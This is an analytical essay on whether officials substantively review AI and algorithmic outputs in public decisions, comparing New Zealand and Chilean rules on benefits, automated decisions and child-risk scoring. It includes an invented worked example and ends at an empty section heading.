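# Keeping a Human as Final Decision-Maker in AI-Assisted Public Decisions: New Zealand, Chile and the Problem of Enforcement

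## What it means for a person to make the final decision

A final decision-maker is the person who has the legal authority to decide a case and who answers for the result. Public agencies now rely on software to score, rank or match the people they deal with, and governments often respond to worries about this with rules that let the software advise an official but require a person to decide. New Zealand and Chile both have public systems meant to work this way, in fields ranging from child protection to sick leave. The protection this gives depends on what the person does between seeing the software's result and signing the decision.

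An invented benefit claim shows the steps. Ruth, an office cleaner, applies for a weekly rent supplement. She qualifies if her income averaged less than $900 a week over the last twelve weeks. She normally earns $780 a week, but two months ago her employer also paid her $2,400 in wages owed since the previous year. Spread over twelve weeks, that adds $200 a week and brings her average to $980. The law in this example lets an official leave out a one-off payment if counting it would misrepresent what the claimant lives on.

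Ruth enters her income in an online form and uploads her payslips, and a clerk checks that the form is complete. The software calculates her average income, compares her record with those of past claimants, and produces a score of 82 out of 100 for the risk of overpayment and the recommendation "decline". An official called Daniel opens the case. His screen shows Ruth's name, her average income, the score in red and two buttons, one to accept the recommendation and one to change it. He accepts it. That evening the agency writes to tell Ruth that her income is over the limit and that she has a month to appeal. If she appeals, a second official will look at the claim.

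The score and the recommendation are advisory outputs, meaning scores, rankings, matches or recommendations that an official may accept or reject. If the agency put the software's result straight into the letter without Daniel, the refusal would be a solely automated decision, which is one that takes effect without a person considering the individual case. Even with Daniel involved, it's unclear what kind of review Ruth got. In a formal review, a person approves or signs the decision, whether or not they examined the case. In a substantive review, a person with the authority, information, time and skill to change the result weighs the case before deciding. Ruth would get the same letter whether Daniel opened the payslips, noticed the $2,400 and concluded that it should count, or just saw red on the screen and clicked.

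Legal definitions tend to express this difference with one adjective. The Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026), which accompanied a bill on New Zealand benefit law, defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement". Britain's data protection law uses the phrase "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces that law, explains in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that a token gesture is not enough. On that reading, if Daniel clicked without looking, Ruth's refusal was solely automated even though his name is on it.

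### Where the person can stand

People are always involved before the software produces a decision. Somebody wrote the averaging rule, Ruth entered her pay and the clerk checked the form. Britain's *Social Security Act 1998* comes close to treating such involvement as sufficient, since it allows a benefit decision "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". That officer need never see the claim. The ICO is stricter for data protection purposes. It says that neither designing a system nor feeding it data counts as meaningful involvement, and that design in particular comes too early to alter any specific outcome. That seems right in Ruth's case, because whoever wrote the averaging rule did not have her back pay in mind.

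Daniel stands between the output and the decision, where most people imagine the human to be. Immigration New Zealand's visa triage puts its officers in the same position. According to the *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* from Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, software gives each visa application a risk rating that guides how much verification it needs, and an immigration officer still assesses and decides every application. Because the rating influences how closely the officer looks, the software has some effect on the result even though the officer makes every decision.

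An agency can also automate favourable decisions and leave refusals to staff. Scotland's benefits service did this for the Scottish Child Payment and a few other benefits, according to an archived page, *Automated decision making*. Under this approach, Ruth's refusal would go to Daniel, while her neighbour's award would go out without human review. New Zealand divides the work differently. Under the bill described in the Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement, software continues a benefit when the client confirms that the details on file are correct, and suspends it when the client doesn't reply in time. Staff step in when the client reports a change, and also when a record has gone unusually long without one, for instance when someone has declared no change in income, housing costs or disability costs for three years. A person therefore checks some of the cases that would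 otherwise be renewed, but software can suspend a benefit for lack of a reply without anyone reviewing the decision. The Ministry acknowledges that people may lose income as a result.

The last stage at which a person can make the decision is on appeal. The New Zealand benefit ministry's standard for automated decisions, reproduced in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), says that appeal reviewers must be human, must be able to correct the decision, and may look beyond the automated part of the process. This is more power than many first-line officials have, but it only helps people who appeal. Ruth would have to work out, from a letter about an average, that the back pay caused the refusal and that an official could have ignored it, and she'd have to find the money for rent in the meantime. The ICO treats a process as solely automated if a human reviews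 the decision only after a challenge, because human involvement has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person.

### What a substantive review needs

Even if Daniel sits in the right place, whether he can do anything useful there depends on the four conditions in the definition. Ruth's claim fails differently for each condition that is missing.

To make the final decision, a person first needs the authority to change the result. Daniel reads the payslips, sees that the $2,400 is old wages and wants to grant the claim, but his screen has no button for changing the result. Australia's aged care system has a similar restriction. Human assessors collect information about an older person's needs, and the Integrated Assessment Tool, mandatory since November 2025, turns it into a funding level and a priority that assessors cannot override. According to iTnews' *Feds move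 to regulate automated decision-making*, some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened came out with less support, and a Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reported that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, recommended changing the law to let assessors override the algorithm. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* points out that the Ombudsman's investigation did not measure how good the algorithm's results are clinically, so it shows that assessors lack authority but provides little evidence of how often they would have been right to use it.

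Authority can also exist on paper but be too burdensome to use. If every change needs a supervisor's approval and counts against Daniel's daily target, he will learn to make few. Where managers measure staff by throughput, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore defines an overseer's authority to include freedom from any career penalty for overriding.

If Daniel had the button but not the payslips, he would see an average of $980, a limit of $900 and a red 82. On those facts the refusal would be correct, and a careful official would make the same mistake as a careless one. A reviewer who has only the software's inputs and its answer can check little more than the arithmetic. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority's July 2025 guidance says assessors must consider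 all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not take in.

Time is the condition that agencies can remove without changing any rule. Daniel has the button and the payslips, but he also has ninety other claims to finish today. The ICO found this pattern when it looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager has been trained to review every candidate's answers, which are shown with a red, amber or green score. The manager reads the green candidates' answers and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. Most of the employers had believed they were using the tools for decision support. These were private firms, but a benefit office with a backlog has the same incentive to give the least review to the people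 the software has marked down. New Zealand's public service union, the Public Service Association, says in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that benefit staff already work with "less time, less support and more cases than ever before". The union was campaigning against job cuts and gave no caseload figures, so its claim needs checking.

Skill is harder to see from outside. Daniel has everything else, but nobody has told him that the software cannot distinguish back pay from a pay rise, or that the law lets him disregard a one-off payment. He sees that the payslips add up and trusts the score. People tend to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which is known as automation bias, and a reviewer who doesn't know where the machine fails has little to help them resist this tendency. *Data Governance for Generative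 and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to have been wrong. A further difficulty, raised in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), is that the better a system performs, the less any person can meaningfully second-guess it. An official who has seen the score prove right two hundred times has a decent reason to stop checking, even though it may be wrong about Ruth.

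All four conditions must hold at once, but none requires Daniel to disagree with the software. He might weigh everything properly and still refuse, which is one reason to be careful when interpreting the override rate, the share of cases in which officials depart from the software's output.

### Why governments want a person to decide

The most technical reason is legal authority. Statutes usually give the power to decide to an official or the head of an agency, and an agency that lets software exercise that power may be acting unlawfully. Stats NZ warns agencies that some statutory powers "cannot be delegated or fettered without parliamentary approval". Parliaments can give that approval, as Britain's did in the 1998 Act. New Zealand passed its Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill in May 2026 partly because discretionary powers in the existing law hindered wider automation. *Governing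 Well in the Algorithmic Age* argues that for some decisions, such as those involving fundamental rights or coercive power, even parliamentary approval is not enough, because a chain of authority that ends in an algorithm never reaches a person. That argument is about legitimacy, and the two statutes suggest that legislatures see no such barrier in law, at least for benefits.

Officials often also have a duty to consider individual circumstances. This reason matters most for Ruth, because the software applied the averaging rule correctly but applying it to her was unjust. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that a 2022 law change in Australia gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payment, but nobody updated the largely automated system to include that step, and it went on stopping payments incorrectly for over two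 years. New Zealand's minister, Louise Upston, said in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that automation there will cover straightforward decisions that need no discretion. The ministry's own standard is looser, and allows discretionary decisions to be automated once the manager responsible for the process has mitigated, removed or accepted the legal risk.

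Someone should also be accountable for the decision, which means being able to explain it and answer for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* borrows a test from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who were writing about autonomous weapons. The test is whether a system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. Putting a name on a decision doesn't pass that test by itself. In the Australian aged care dispute, the independent MP Monique Ryan accused the health department of blaming human assessors for the tool's bad results, and The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* added that the department forbids assessors to correct the tool. If that is a fair account, the assessors are blamed for decisions they had no power to change.

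The most practical-sounding reason to leave the final decision to a person is that a person might correct the machine's errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), which arose from one complaint by a man it calls Mr D, urges agencies to be willing to check automated decisions. Whether people are good at catching such errors is an empirical question.

Dignity is the hardest of the reasons to measure. In the Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people’s survival* (2026), Ricardo Menéndez March said a computer "cannot see the unique circumstances or humanity of someone in poverty". The opposition press release offers no evidence about outcomes in New Zealand, but his point doesn't entirely depend on outcomes. Ruth may reasonably want another person to have heard her case even if the answer would have been no.

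It is easy to meet one of these aims without the others. When Daniel sees red on his screen and clicks, an authorised official has made the decision, so the legal requirement may well be met. But none of the other aims are. Nobody considered the back pay, the error stands, and no one has heard Ruth. Daniel is accountable in name, but he couldn't explain the refusal beyond reading out the score. A programmer, meanwhile, could add a check for one-off payments that would correct Ruth's claim and every similar one without any official considering her at all. A government that promises a human decision may have any of these aims in mind, though an official's signature is the easiest to deliver.

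### What makes the rule enforceable

A rule is enforceable if someone can detect a breach, prove it, and obtain a remedy or impose a penalty. Suppose a rule requires an official to personally consider every refusal, and Daniel has clicked through two hundred in an afternoon. The breach is hard to detect because Ruth sees one letter and only the agency can see the pattern. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues more generally that outsiders cannot reliably observe how much effort decision-makers put in or when they depart from standards. Outsiders may not even know that software is involved. iTnews reported that when Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so.

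Proof requires the right records. The ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved, but a log entry showing that Daniel pressed "accept" at 10:42 proves only that a formal review took place. To show that he didn't consider the case, Ruth's lawyer would want to know how long he had it open, whether he looked at the payslips and what reasons he wrote down. Somebody must also have the power to act on the proof by setting the refusal aside, ordering a fresh decision or penalising the agency. The Commonwealth Ombudsman can find that an agency acted unlawfully and recommend a remedy. In the job seekers' case, the agencies accepted its seven recommendations, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). If they had refused, its power to recommend would not have been enough to make them comply.

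## What official rules in New Zealand and Chile ask for

New Zealand has no general law on when a person must make a government decision that software has helped with. The Law Commission (2026), which advises the government on law reform, acknowledged this in April when it announced a review of automated decision-making, and said there were no overarching standards or guidance either. Agencies work from documents that various offices have issued since 2018, most of them advisory. The documents with the firmest commitments to a human decision tend to have the least legal force, while a standard made under benefit law guarantees one mainly to people who appeal.

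The amount of software these documents must cover is growing quickly. In 2025, the Government Chief Digital Officer's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* recorded 272 uses of AI at 70 agencies, with 55 in operation. A year later, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* counted 545 uses at only 59 organisations, with 167 in operation. Few of the 2025 uses dealt directly with customers, while more than half of the 2026 uses supported public-facing services "directly or indirectly", which could mean anything from scoring a claim to drafting a web page. Neither survey's published results show how many uses feed into a decision about a particular person, so it's unclear how many officials are in Daniel's position.

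### The 2018 stocktake

New Zealand's official policy started from the finding that humans "review and decide on almost all significant decisions". Stats NZ's *Algorithm assessment report* (2018) based this conclusion on fourteen agencies' answers to a standard set of questions, collected in June and July 2018 after two ministers asked officials to find out which algorithms agencies were using. The agencies were describing their own practice, and the exercise did not test what officials did with the algorithms' outputs. The answers are decent evidence that a person usually signed the decision, but they do little to show that the person examined the case.

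The agencies described two exceptions. Inland Revenue could take money from someone's bank account or wages to meet obligations such as child support, after giving the person a chance to settle the matter. A bill then before Parliament would let an electronic system add fines to existing payment arrangements and order deductions, without a collections officer making the decision. Yet the report says that no agency described a significant negative decision that a system made automatically and without human oversight. That is hard to reconcile with the two exceptions unless a chance to talk to someone before or after the deduction counts as oversight, which is much less than having a person decide.

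In its report, Stats NZ thought that when an algorithm matters to a decision that significantly affects someone's life, the public could fairly expect a human to have used judgement, both along the way and in settling the outcome. Daniel's click would not meet that expectation. But Stats NZ only recommended that agencies consider how they might develop formal policies on the balance between automated and human decisions. It also acknowledged that people may not decide better than computers, and argued for keeping them partly because the public finds a human decision-maker a more familiar form of accountability.

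### The Algorithm Charter

The New Zealand government released the Algorithm Charter in July 2020. data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* lists 29 signatories, including the police, the accident compensation agency and the ministries responsible for benefits, children and immigration. The law firm Buddle Findlay points out in *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms* that signing is voluntary.

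Signatories promise to "retain human oversight" by naming a contact point for public inquiries about algorithms, providing a channel for challenging or appealing decisions that algorithms informed, and clearly explaining the role of humans in those decisions. None of these steps requires a person to review the software's output before the agency decides. Suppose Ruth's agency moved Daniel to another job and let the software refuse claims by itself. The agency could still keep this commitment by publishing a phone number, offering an appeal and stating plainly that no human takes part in the first decision.

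The agency would have other commitments, such as managing bias, consulting the people affected and having its algorithms regularly peer reviewed. These might well catch a badly designed averaging rule. But the oversight commitment is about disclosure and the chance to object. It doesn't cover the powers, information, time or skill of whoever hears the objection, which are the four conditions of substantive review. It also doesn't specify that a human must hear the objection.

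The Charter is usefully broad. It has no technical definition of an algorithm, because a very simple one can do as much harm as a complex one. Agencies instead rate the likelihood and severity of unintended harm and apply the commitments according to that rating. This spares them from assessing every minor business rule, but it also means that each agency judges whether its own systems are risky enough for the commitments to apply. The consultancy Taylor Fry completed an independent review of the Charter's first year in December 2021.

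Two years later, Stats NZ published an impact assessment guide that turns the commitments into questions for project teams. A short screening questionnaire replaced the original risk rating. It asks whether the algorithm is likely to automate, aid, replace or inform a decision with a material impact, meaning one that could harm someone's rights, opportunities or access to important services. One of the guide's examples is a machine learning score that helps a department decide who is eligible for benefits. Ruth's risk score would therefore need a full assessment even though Daniel makes the decision.

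In that assessment, the agency has to say whether the algorithm replaces a decision a person would otherwise make, replaces judgement or discretion, or only assists. Another question concerns automation bias, for which the guide suggests reminding staff on screen to use their own judgement, allowing them to ignore recommendations, and training them with examples of how the system goes wrong. The guide also recommends an audit trail for the algorithm's predictions and decisions, and a manual process to fall back on if the algorithm performs badly.

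This is much more useful to Daniel than the Charter's wording. He would get the authority to depart from the score, and probably enough training to know that the score can't account for back pay. The advice on oversight doesn't cover whether he can see the payslips or how many claims he must finish in a day.

An agency may also answer that its algorithm replaces human judgement entirely, and still proceed. The guide's general principle is that systems with less human oversight need more testing and stricter governance. This is sensible for some systems, but under it, a human decision is one of several safeguards an agency can choose from. Decision-makers inside the agency use the completed assessment to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Agencies can use all, part or none of the guide.

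### Benefit law

The benefit ministry's standard for automated decisions has a firmer basis because the Social Security Act provides for it. The version in the New Zealand Gazette took effect on 7 May 2026. It applies to automated decisions that could affect someone's obligations or their entitlement to support, although the chief executive can approve exceptions.

Much of the standard covers what the Ministry must tell people. It must publish which decisions it automates and what role humans play. It must also tell each person affected the outcome, who is accountable and how to challenge the decision, and it must keep the channel for challenges separate from the one for general inquiries. If the Ministry ran Ruth's scheme without Daniel, she would at least learn that a computer had refused her and where to complain. The human who heard her appeal would have wide powers, but the standard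 doesn't specify how much time or training that person should have.

The standard brings a human in earlier mainly when something is wrong with the software. If the Ministry cannot remove bias or discrimination from an automated process, or sufficiently reduce it, it must add "substantial human involvement". It can also do this when later monitoring finds a problem, instead of simply correcting it. The standard never defines "substantial", but it covers only automated decisions, and a decision no longer counts as automated once a person is substantially involved. On a generous reading, the Ministry could respond to a biased score by adding an official who clicks "accept". Ruth would then lose the standard's protections, though not any other rights she had under benefit law, even if the official did nothing to review the score. A stricter reading would avoid this, but the Ministry itself is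 the first to decide whether a person's involvement is substantial.

The Act that Parliament passed later that month extends what the Ministry can automate. According to the Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the Ministry may approve an electronic system to make any decision or exercise any power under the provisions the law specifies. The law also sets out what the standard must take into account and requires wider consultation on it, including with the Human Rights Commissioner. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported those safeguards but remained concerned about such a general power. The Ministry believed the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

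Parliament had little time to examine that disagreement. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reported that the government had rushed the bill through under urgency. It became law on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), and came into force on 1 July. The advocacy group CCS Disability Action objects in *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) that the public had no chance to make submissions. It also cites a warning from the Human Rights Commission that skipping the select committee removed a critical step for testing the safeguards. The group opposes the law outright, but its complaint about process is reasonable even if one supports the policy, because a committee might have asked what "substantial" means.

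### Advice to agencies and regulators

The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Public Service AI Framework* is the current reference for the public service as a whole. It calls for oversight "by accountable humans with appropriate authority and capability at every stage", but is, in its own words, "not binding". This wording covers authority and skill, but not the other two conditions, information and time. It also asks for human oversight rather than a human decision. A manager who checks the software's error rate every month is overseeing it, but Ruth could still receive a refusal that no one had considered.

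The Framework's scope is narrower than the Charter's because it covers only AI, which it defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or other outputs. The risk score of 82 fits that definition, but the averaging rule that defeated her claim may not, since a programmer wrote the rule in advance and the software only calculated the result.

In separate guidance on generative AI, the Government Chief Digital Officer says that agencies should always involve accountable humans and that decision-makers should have "the necessary authority and skills to make informed choices". The word "informed" at least suggests that they need information. But this guidance doesn't cover the new benefit automation, which the Ministry told reporters would not involve generative AI. An assurance model for checking agencies' use of AI and a central hub for AI registries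 are still to come, according to the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027*.

The guidance for regulators goes furthest. The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026) tells their leaders that decisions affecting rights, obligations or public trust "must be made by authorised decision-makers, not automated systems". It names licensing, enforcement and compliance assessments, along with any decision open to review, appeal or challenge. Despite the word "must", the guidance is advisory and sets no penalty for ignoring it. It includes a checklist for leaders to work through before they start a project.

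It expects an unusual amount from the reviewer. The Ministry for Regulation warns that a human in the process is necessary but not sufficient, because automation bias can set in as reviewers grow used to a system. Reviewers should understand the system well enough to question it, and be able to explain and defend their decision independently of what the AI suggested. Under that test, Daniel could not refuse Ruth's claim by pointing to the 82. He would have to explain why her circumstances fell outside the law, and would probably find the back pay while working that out.

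The Ministry also wants agencies to check periodically how reviewers engage with the software and how it performs, and to keep an audit trail that lets someone reconstruct the decision. It notes that people tend to defer to authoritative-looking outputs when they are short of time, but it doesn't say how much time a reviewer should have.

Part of this advice rests on section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982, which lets a person affected by a decision seek information about how the agency reached it. The Ministry concludes that agencies must document what part AI played. Ruth could use section 23 to find out that a score was involved and to get reasons for the decision, but it doesn't entitle her to a particular kind of reviewer.

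The guidance looks too lenient on triage. It lists sorting applications by risk indicators among the lower-risk uses because no statutory decision takes place at that point. But a rating can influence the later decision, as it does in New Zealand's visa triage. An official who sees only a brief summary of a "low-risk" file may never look at the details that would have changed the result.

The type of output matters too. The guidance describes an assistant at the Department of Conservation that helps staff find relevant passages in long statutory and policy documents. It answers questions in plain language and cites the official text, so an adviser can check the passage and disagree with the answer. About 30 of a potential 80 to 100 staff use it repeatedly. A tool like this helps reviewers understand the rules, whereas a score with two buttons makes it easy to skip them. The only evidence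 that the assistant works is early staff feedback about saving time, which doesn't show whether advisers' decisions have improved.

The Ministry for Regulation published this guidance in the same month that Parliament widened the benefit ministry's power to automate. The two do not conflict legally, because the guidance is for regulators and a statute would override it anyway. But a business seeking a licence can cite official advice that a person should decide its case, while software may suspend the income of a beneficiary who misses a deadline.

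### One agency's own rule

The Social Investment Agency, which works on how the government directs its social spending, makes the plainest promise. Its June 2025 staff policy, released in answer to an information request, states that "People always make the final decisions, not AI" (Social Investment Agency, 2026). The policy applies to employees, contractors, consultants, secondees, interns and volunteers, and the agency may treat improper use of AI as a serious matter. It also instructs staff to work only within the Algorithm Charter, which was a voluntary commitment for the agency.

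This policy requires staff to complete training, read everything AI produces before sharing it, check the facts and apply their own judgement. A colleague must also review important work. These are good habits, but they mainly suit someone drafting a report or summarising documents. The policy forbids staff to use AI to analyse any personal data, so the agency can promise that people always make the decisions without having to account for someone like Daniel, who has ninety claims to finish and a score for each.

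The agency uses software to read suppliers' invoices and check the details, and says a human will review each one until the agency is confident in the product. This is sensible for invoices, but it shows that an agency can treat human review as a stage of testing, to be dropped once the software seems reliable, and a benefit agency might reason the same way.

Other agencies may have no such rule. Pennington (2026) reported in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment gave up work on an AI policy in March 2026, the same month it received a recommendation to expand AI "across all common processes". Staff who had raised concerns about governance and risk assessment were not told that the policy had been dropped. The ministry includes Immigration New Zealand, which runs the visa triage. The ministry remains a signatory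 to the Charter, but the Charter doesn't require an immigration officer to decide anything.

### The wordings side by side

The table compares the New Zealand documents' wording on oversight. The last column lists the conditions of substantive review that the wording leaves out. For the benefit standard, the column refers to the person who hears an appeal.

| Document | Force | Named contact | Right to challenge | Human decision | Meaningful human decision | Conditions left out |
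|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Charter | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | No | No | All four |
| Impact assessment guide | Optional | Through the Charter | Yes | Agency states whether there is one | Advice on automation bias | Information, time |
| Benefit automation standard | Made under statute | Yes | Yes, to a human | On appeal, or to deal with bias and other faults | "Substantial", undefined | Time, skill |
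| Public Service AI Framework | Not binding | Not specified | Not specified | Oversight only | "Authority and capability" | Information, time |
| Ministry for Regulation guidance | Advice | Not specified | Yes, to a human | Yes, where rights are affected | Yes | Time |
| Social Investment Agency policy | Binds staff | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, always | Staff must check facts and use judgement | Time |

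The Charter calls only for disclosure and a way to object. The benefit standard adds human involvement, but for most people only after the decision has been made. Only the rules in the last two rows call for a person to make the decision, and neither gives the public a new right to insist on it.

No row in the table covers how much time a reviewer gets, which is a serious gap. None of these wordings would clearly forbid an agency from giving Daniel the payslips, thorough training and a button for changing the result, then setting him a target of two hundred claims a day. A court or an ombudsman might still object on other grounds. A rule could address time, for instance by requiring agencies to record how long reviewers spend on refusals. A minimum number of minutes per case would be a crude measure, though, because reviewers could easily meet it by leaving a file open.

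### Chile and the question of what counts

Chile's main documents from 2023 and 2024 cover how public bodies use, buy and disclose this kind of software. Circular 711 of 2023 gives guidelines for using AI tools in the public sector, and Directive 44 of the same year advises public bodies on purchasing. Resolution 372 of 2024 comes from the Transparency Council, which oversees access to public information. Despite its name, it is a recommendation on what agencies should disclose about their algorithms.

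Chile's Resolution 372 covers systems that assist a decision as well as systems that replace one, so Daniel's score would fall within it whether he studied the payslips or just clicked. Under New Zealand's benefit standard, someone would first have to decide whether his involvement was "substantial", and the agency has a reason to say that it was. The New Zealand Law Commission's review also uses a broad definition that covers technologies that assist decision-making. Its *Terms of Reference* include everything from simple "if X, then Y" rules to AI agents that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, so both Ruth's averaging rule and her risk score would be in scope.

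A broad definition may burden agencies with describing many harmless tools. Disclosure also doesn't oblige anyone to review a case. Ruth's agency could follow Resolution 372 by publishing an accurate account of its scoring system while Daniel went on accepting every recommendation. But Ruth would at least know that a score existed, which she couldn't have learned from her refusal letter.

Purchasing rules can affect the reviewer in a more practical way, because agencies often use the contract to settle what the software will show and record. An agency could require a screen that shows the payslips beside the score and a log of which documents the official opened. Adding either after the purchase may be expensive, and by then officials like Daniel will have been working without them.

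## Child-risk scores in New Zealand and Chile

Daniel saw Ruth's claim because she applied for the supplement. Child protection agencies can use a score earlier, to choose which families to contact. Researchers in New Zealand proposed such a score in 2012, and six years later some of them began building one for Chile. Officials in both countries described it as a support for professional judgement, but caseworkers can only judge the families they know about, and the score helps determine which families those are.

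### From records to a list of families

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely a future event is for a given person. To build one for child protection, developers link the records that public bodies hold about each child and choose an outcome to predict. They then use past cases to work out a formula that gives each child a score. The agency sets a threshold or ranks the children, and caseworkers contact the families of the children with the highest scores.

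A team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan developed the New Zealand model. In *Vulnerable Children* (2012), the team proposed scoring a child at the start of each new period on a main welfare benefit. According to Tim Dare's *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (2013), they built the model from benefit and child protection records covering 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families received a benefit before the child turned two. These children made up about a third of all births in the period.

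Nobody can observe all maltreatment, so the team predicted whether a child would have a substantiated finding of abuse or neglect by age five. A child whose abuse was never discovered therefore counts as not abused. The team looked for patterns in 70% of the children and kept 132 facts about the child, family, household and neighbourhood that helped to predict a finding.

A common way to turn such facts into a score, which the Ministry of Social Development used in its own later version, is logistic regression:

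p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here p is the estimated probability of the outcome. Each x is a fact from the records, such as whether the police have attended violence at the home, and each b is that fact's weight, estimated from past cases. A caseworker who sees only p can't tell whether it is high because of something that happened last week or because of several old entries about the parents.

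The team then tested its model on the other 30% of children. Of those in the top tenth by score, 48% had a finding by the age of five, compared with about 2% in the bottom tenth. The area under the curve, the usual summary of accuracy, was about 76%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen child with a finding would have a higher score than a randomly chosen child without one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

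The last choice was whom to help, and the team suggested offering intensive services to the top two tenths, about 5% of all New Zealand children. Dare's figures imply that about 540 of every 10,000 children would have a finding by the age of five. Services would be offered to the families of 500 children, including roughly 200 of those 540. The other 300 or so children would have no finding. About 340 children would have a finding but their families would not be offered services, and about 90 of these children would have no score because their families hadn't received a benefit early enough.

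### Who looks at the families left off

Suppose a local office has room for 200 families and receives a ranked list of 4,000 children. A caseworker visits the family of the child ranked tenth, finds that the father's drug problem ended years ago and closes the case. This substantive review corrects the model's mistake. The child ranked 2,400th has a violent stepfather who moved in last month, but he isn't in any of the records, so the child's score is low and nobody visits.

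The stepfather is my invention in the details only, so to speak; officials expected cases like it.

The Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive Modelling*, a set of questions and answers about the project, warned that a model could miss a child if an abusive adult had recently joined the household, the mother had severe postnatal depression, or the family's records were under another name.

Human review is therefore much better at correcting scores that are too high than scores that are too low. A visit can show that a high score was wrong, but families with low scores usually aren't visited. Even a caseworker with the authority, information, time and skill to review all 200 families properly would not help the child in place 2,400. The office's records would probably look reassuring too, because they'd describe the families it visited.

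A teacher, nurse or other adult can still report a concern about the child, so it matters whether an agency keeps other ways of finding children at risk once it has a list. The office could also visit a few low-scoring families at random to see what the model misses. But it would be questioning parents about their children's safety without a particular reason, and many would resent it.

### What New Zealand's reviewers said about judgement

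Vaithianathan's team asked for a full ethical evaluation before anyone used its model, and the ministry commissioned one from Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland. He took the team's accuracy claims as given and concluded that using the model was ethically justified provided the ministry addressed his 17 recommendations.

Several of Dare's recommendations concern professional judgement. He wanted health workers and other front-line staff to go on referring children as before, which would give some protection to families with low scores. For families with high scores, he wanted experienced professionals to decide on the response, knowing that the model would put some families in the wrong category. He also recommended training against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits an existing belief, because a social worker who expects neglect may see it in an untidy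 kitchen.

He also recommended that families be free to refuse help and that only senior, carefully trained staff see the information. Both measures would limit what a high score could do to a family. Dare left open, however, whether staff would see scores or just a list of names. A list would prevent a striking score from influencing staff, but they couldn't tell a family that had barely crossed the threshold from one with the highest score.

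Dare's main argument for the model was that existing child protection work also misses children and intrudes on families who would never have harmed theirs, so it's unfair to judge the model against perfect foresight. This is a good argument, but it needs evidence that social workers make better decisions with the score than without it, and in 2013 there was none from New Zealand. The estimate that the programme could prevent 280 cases of maltreatment for every two years it ran assumed that half the families would accept help, and it took its success rate from an American home-visiting programme.

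The ministry then tested whether it could score all newborns, publishing the results in its *Final report on feasibility of using predictive risk modelling*. Patrick Graham, a principal statistician at Stats NZ, assessed an earlier draft in *Review of "Interim findings on the feasibility of using predictive risk modelling"* (2013). He found the methods generally sound and compared the score to a medical screening test, where a positive result leads to a proper investigation and treatment follows only if the investigation confirms the need. He agreed with the researchers that the score shouldn't be the only input, and that professionals should keep referring children it did not flag.

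Graham also suggested a way to think about the threshold. Let c₁ be the cost of wrongly flagging a child and c₂ the cost of missing one who is later maltreated. Flagging a child with probability p of maltreatment has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₁, and not flagging the child has an expected cost of pc₂. Flagging is cheaper when

p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If missing a child is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.25. Three out of four children at that threshold would be false alarms, which someone might reasonably accept if the consequence is a friendly visit. Graham wasn't sure the formula carried over directly to this model, but the formula does show that somebody has to decide how bad each error is before any caseworker opens a file.

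At every threshold in the draft, fewer than half of the flagged children had a finding of maltreatment by the age of five. Māori made up a larger share of the flagged children than of the children known to have been maltreated, so the errors also fell unevenly. The study proposed separate models for different groups, but Graham warned that these could be unstable because each would be based on fewer cases.

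His review was one of several for the ministry. TCC Group's *Peer Review Report I* examined the statistics and the quality of the records, while Fluke and Wulczyn (2013), two American researchers, reviewed both the interim and final versions. This was unusually thorough checking for a tool not yet in use, but it mostly covered the model because there were no caseworkers using the tool to observe.

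According to later figures in the Otago Daily Times' *CYF in child abuse predictor trial*, the 5% of newborns with the highest scores would have included 32% of the children with substantiated maltreatment by the age of five. The other 68% would have had lower scores, so identifying them would have depended on the other referral routes.

### The study the minister stopped

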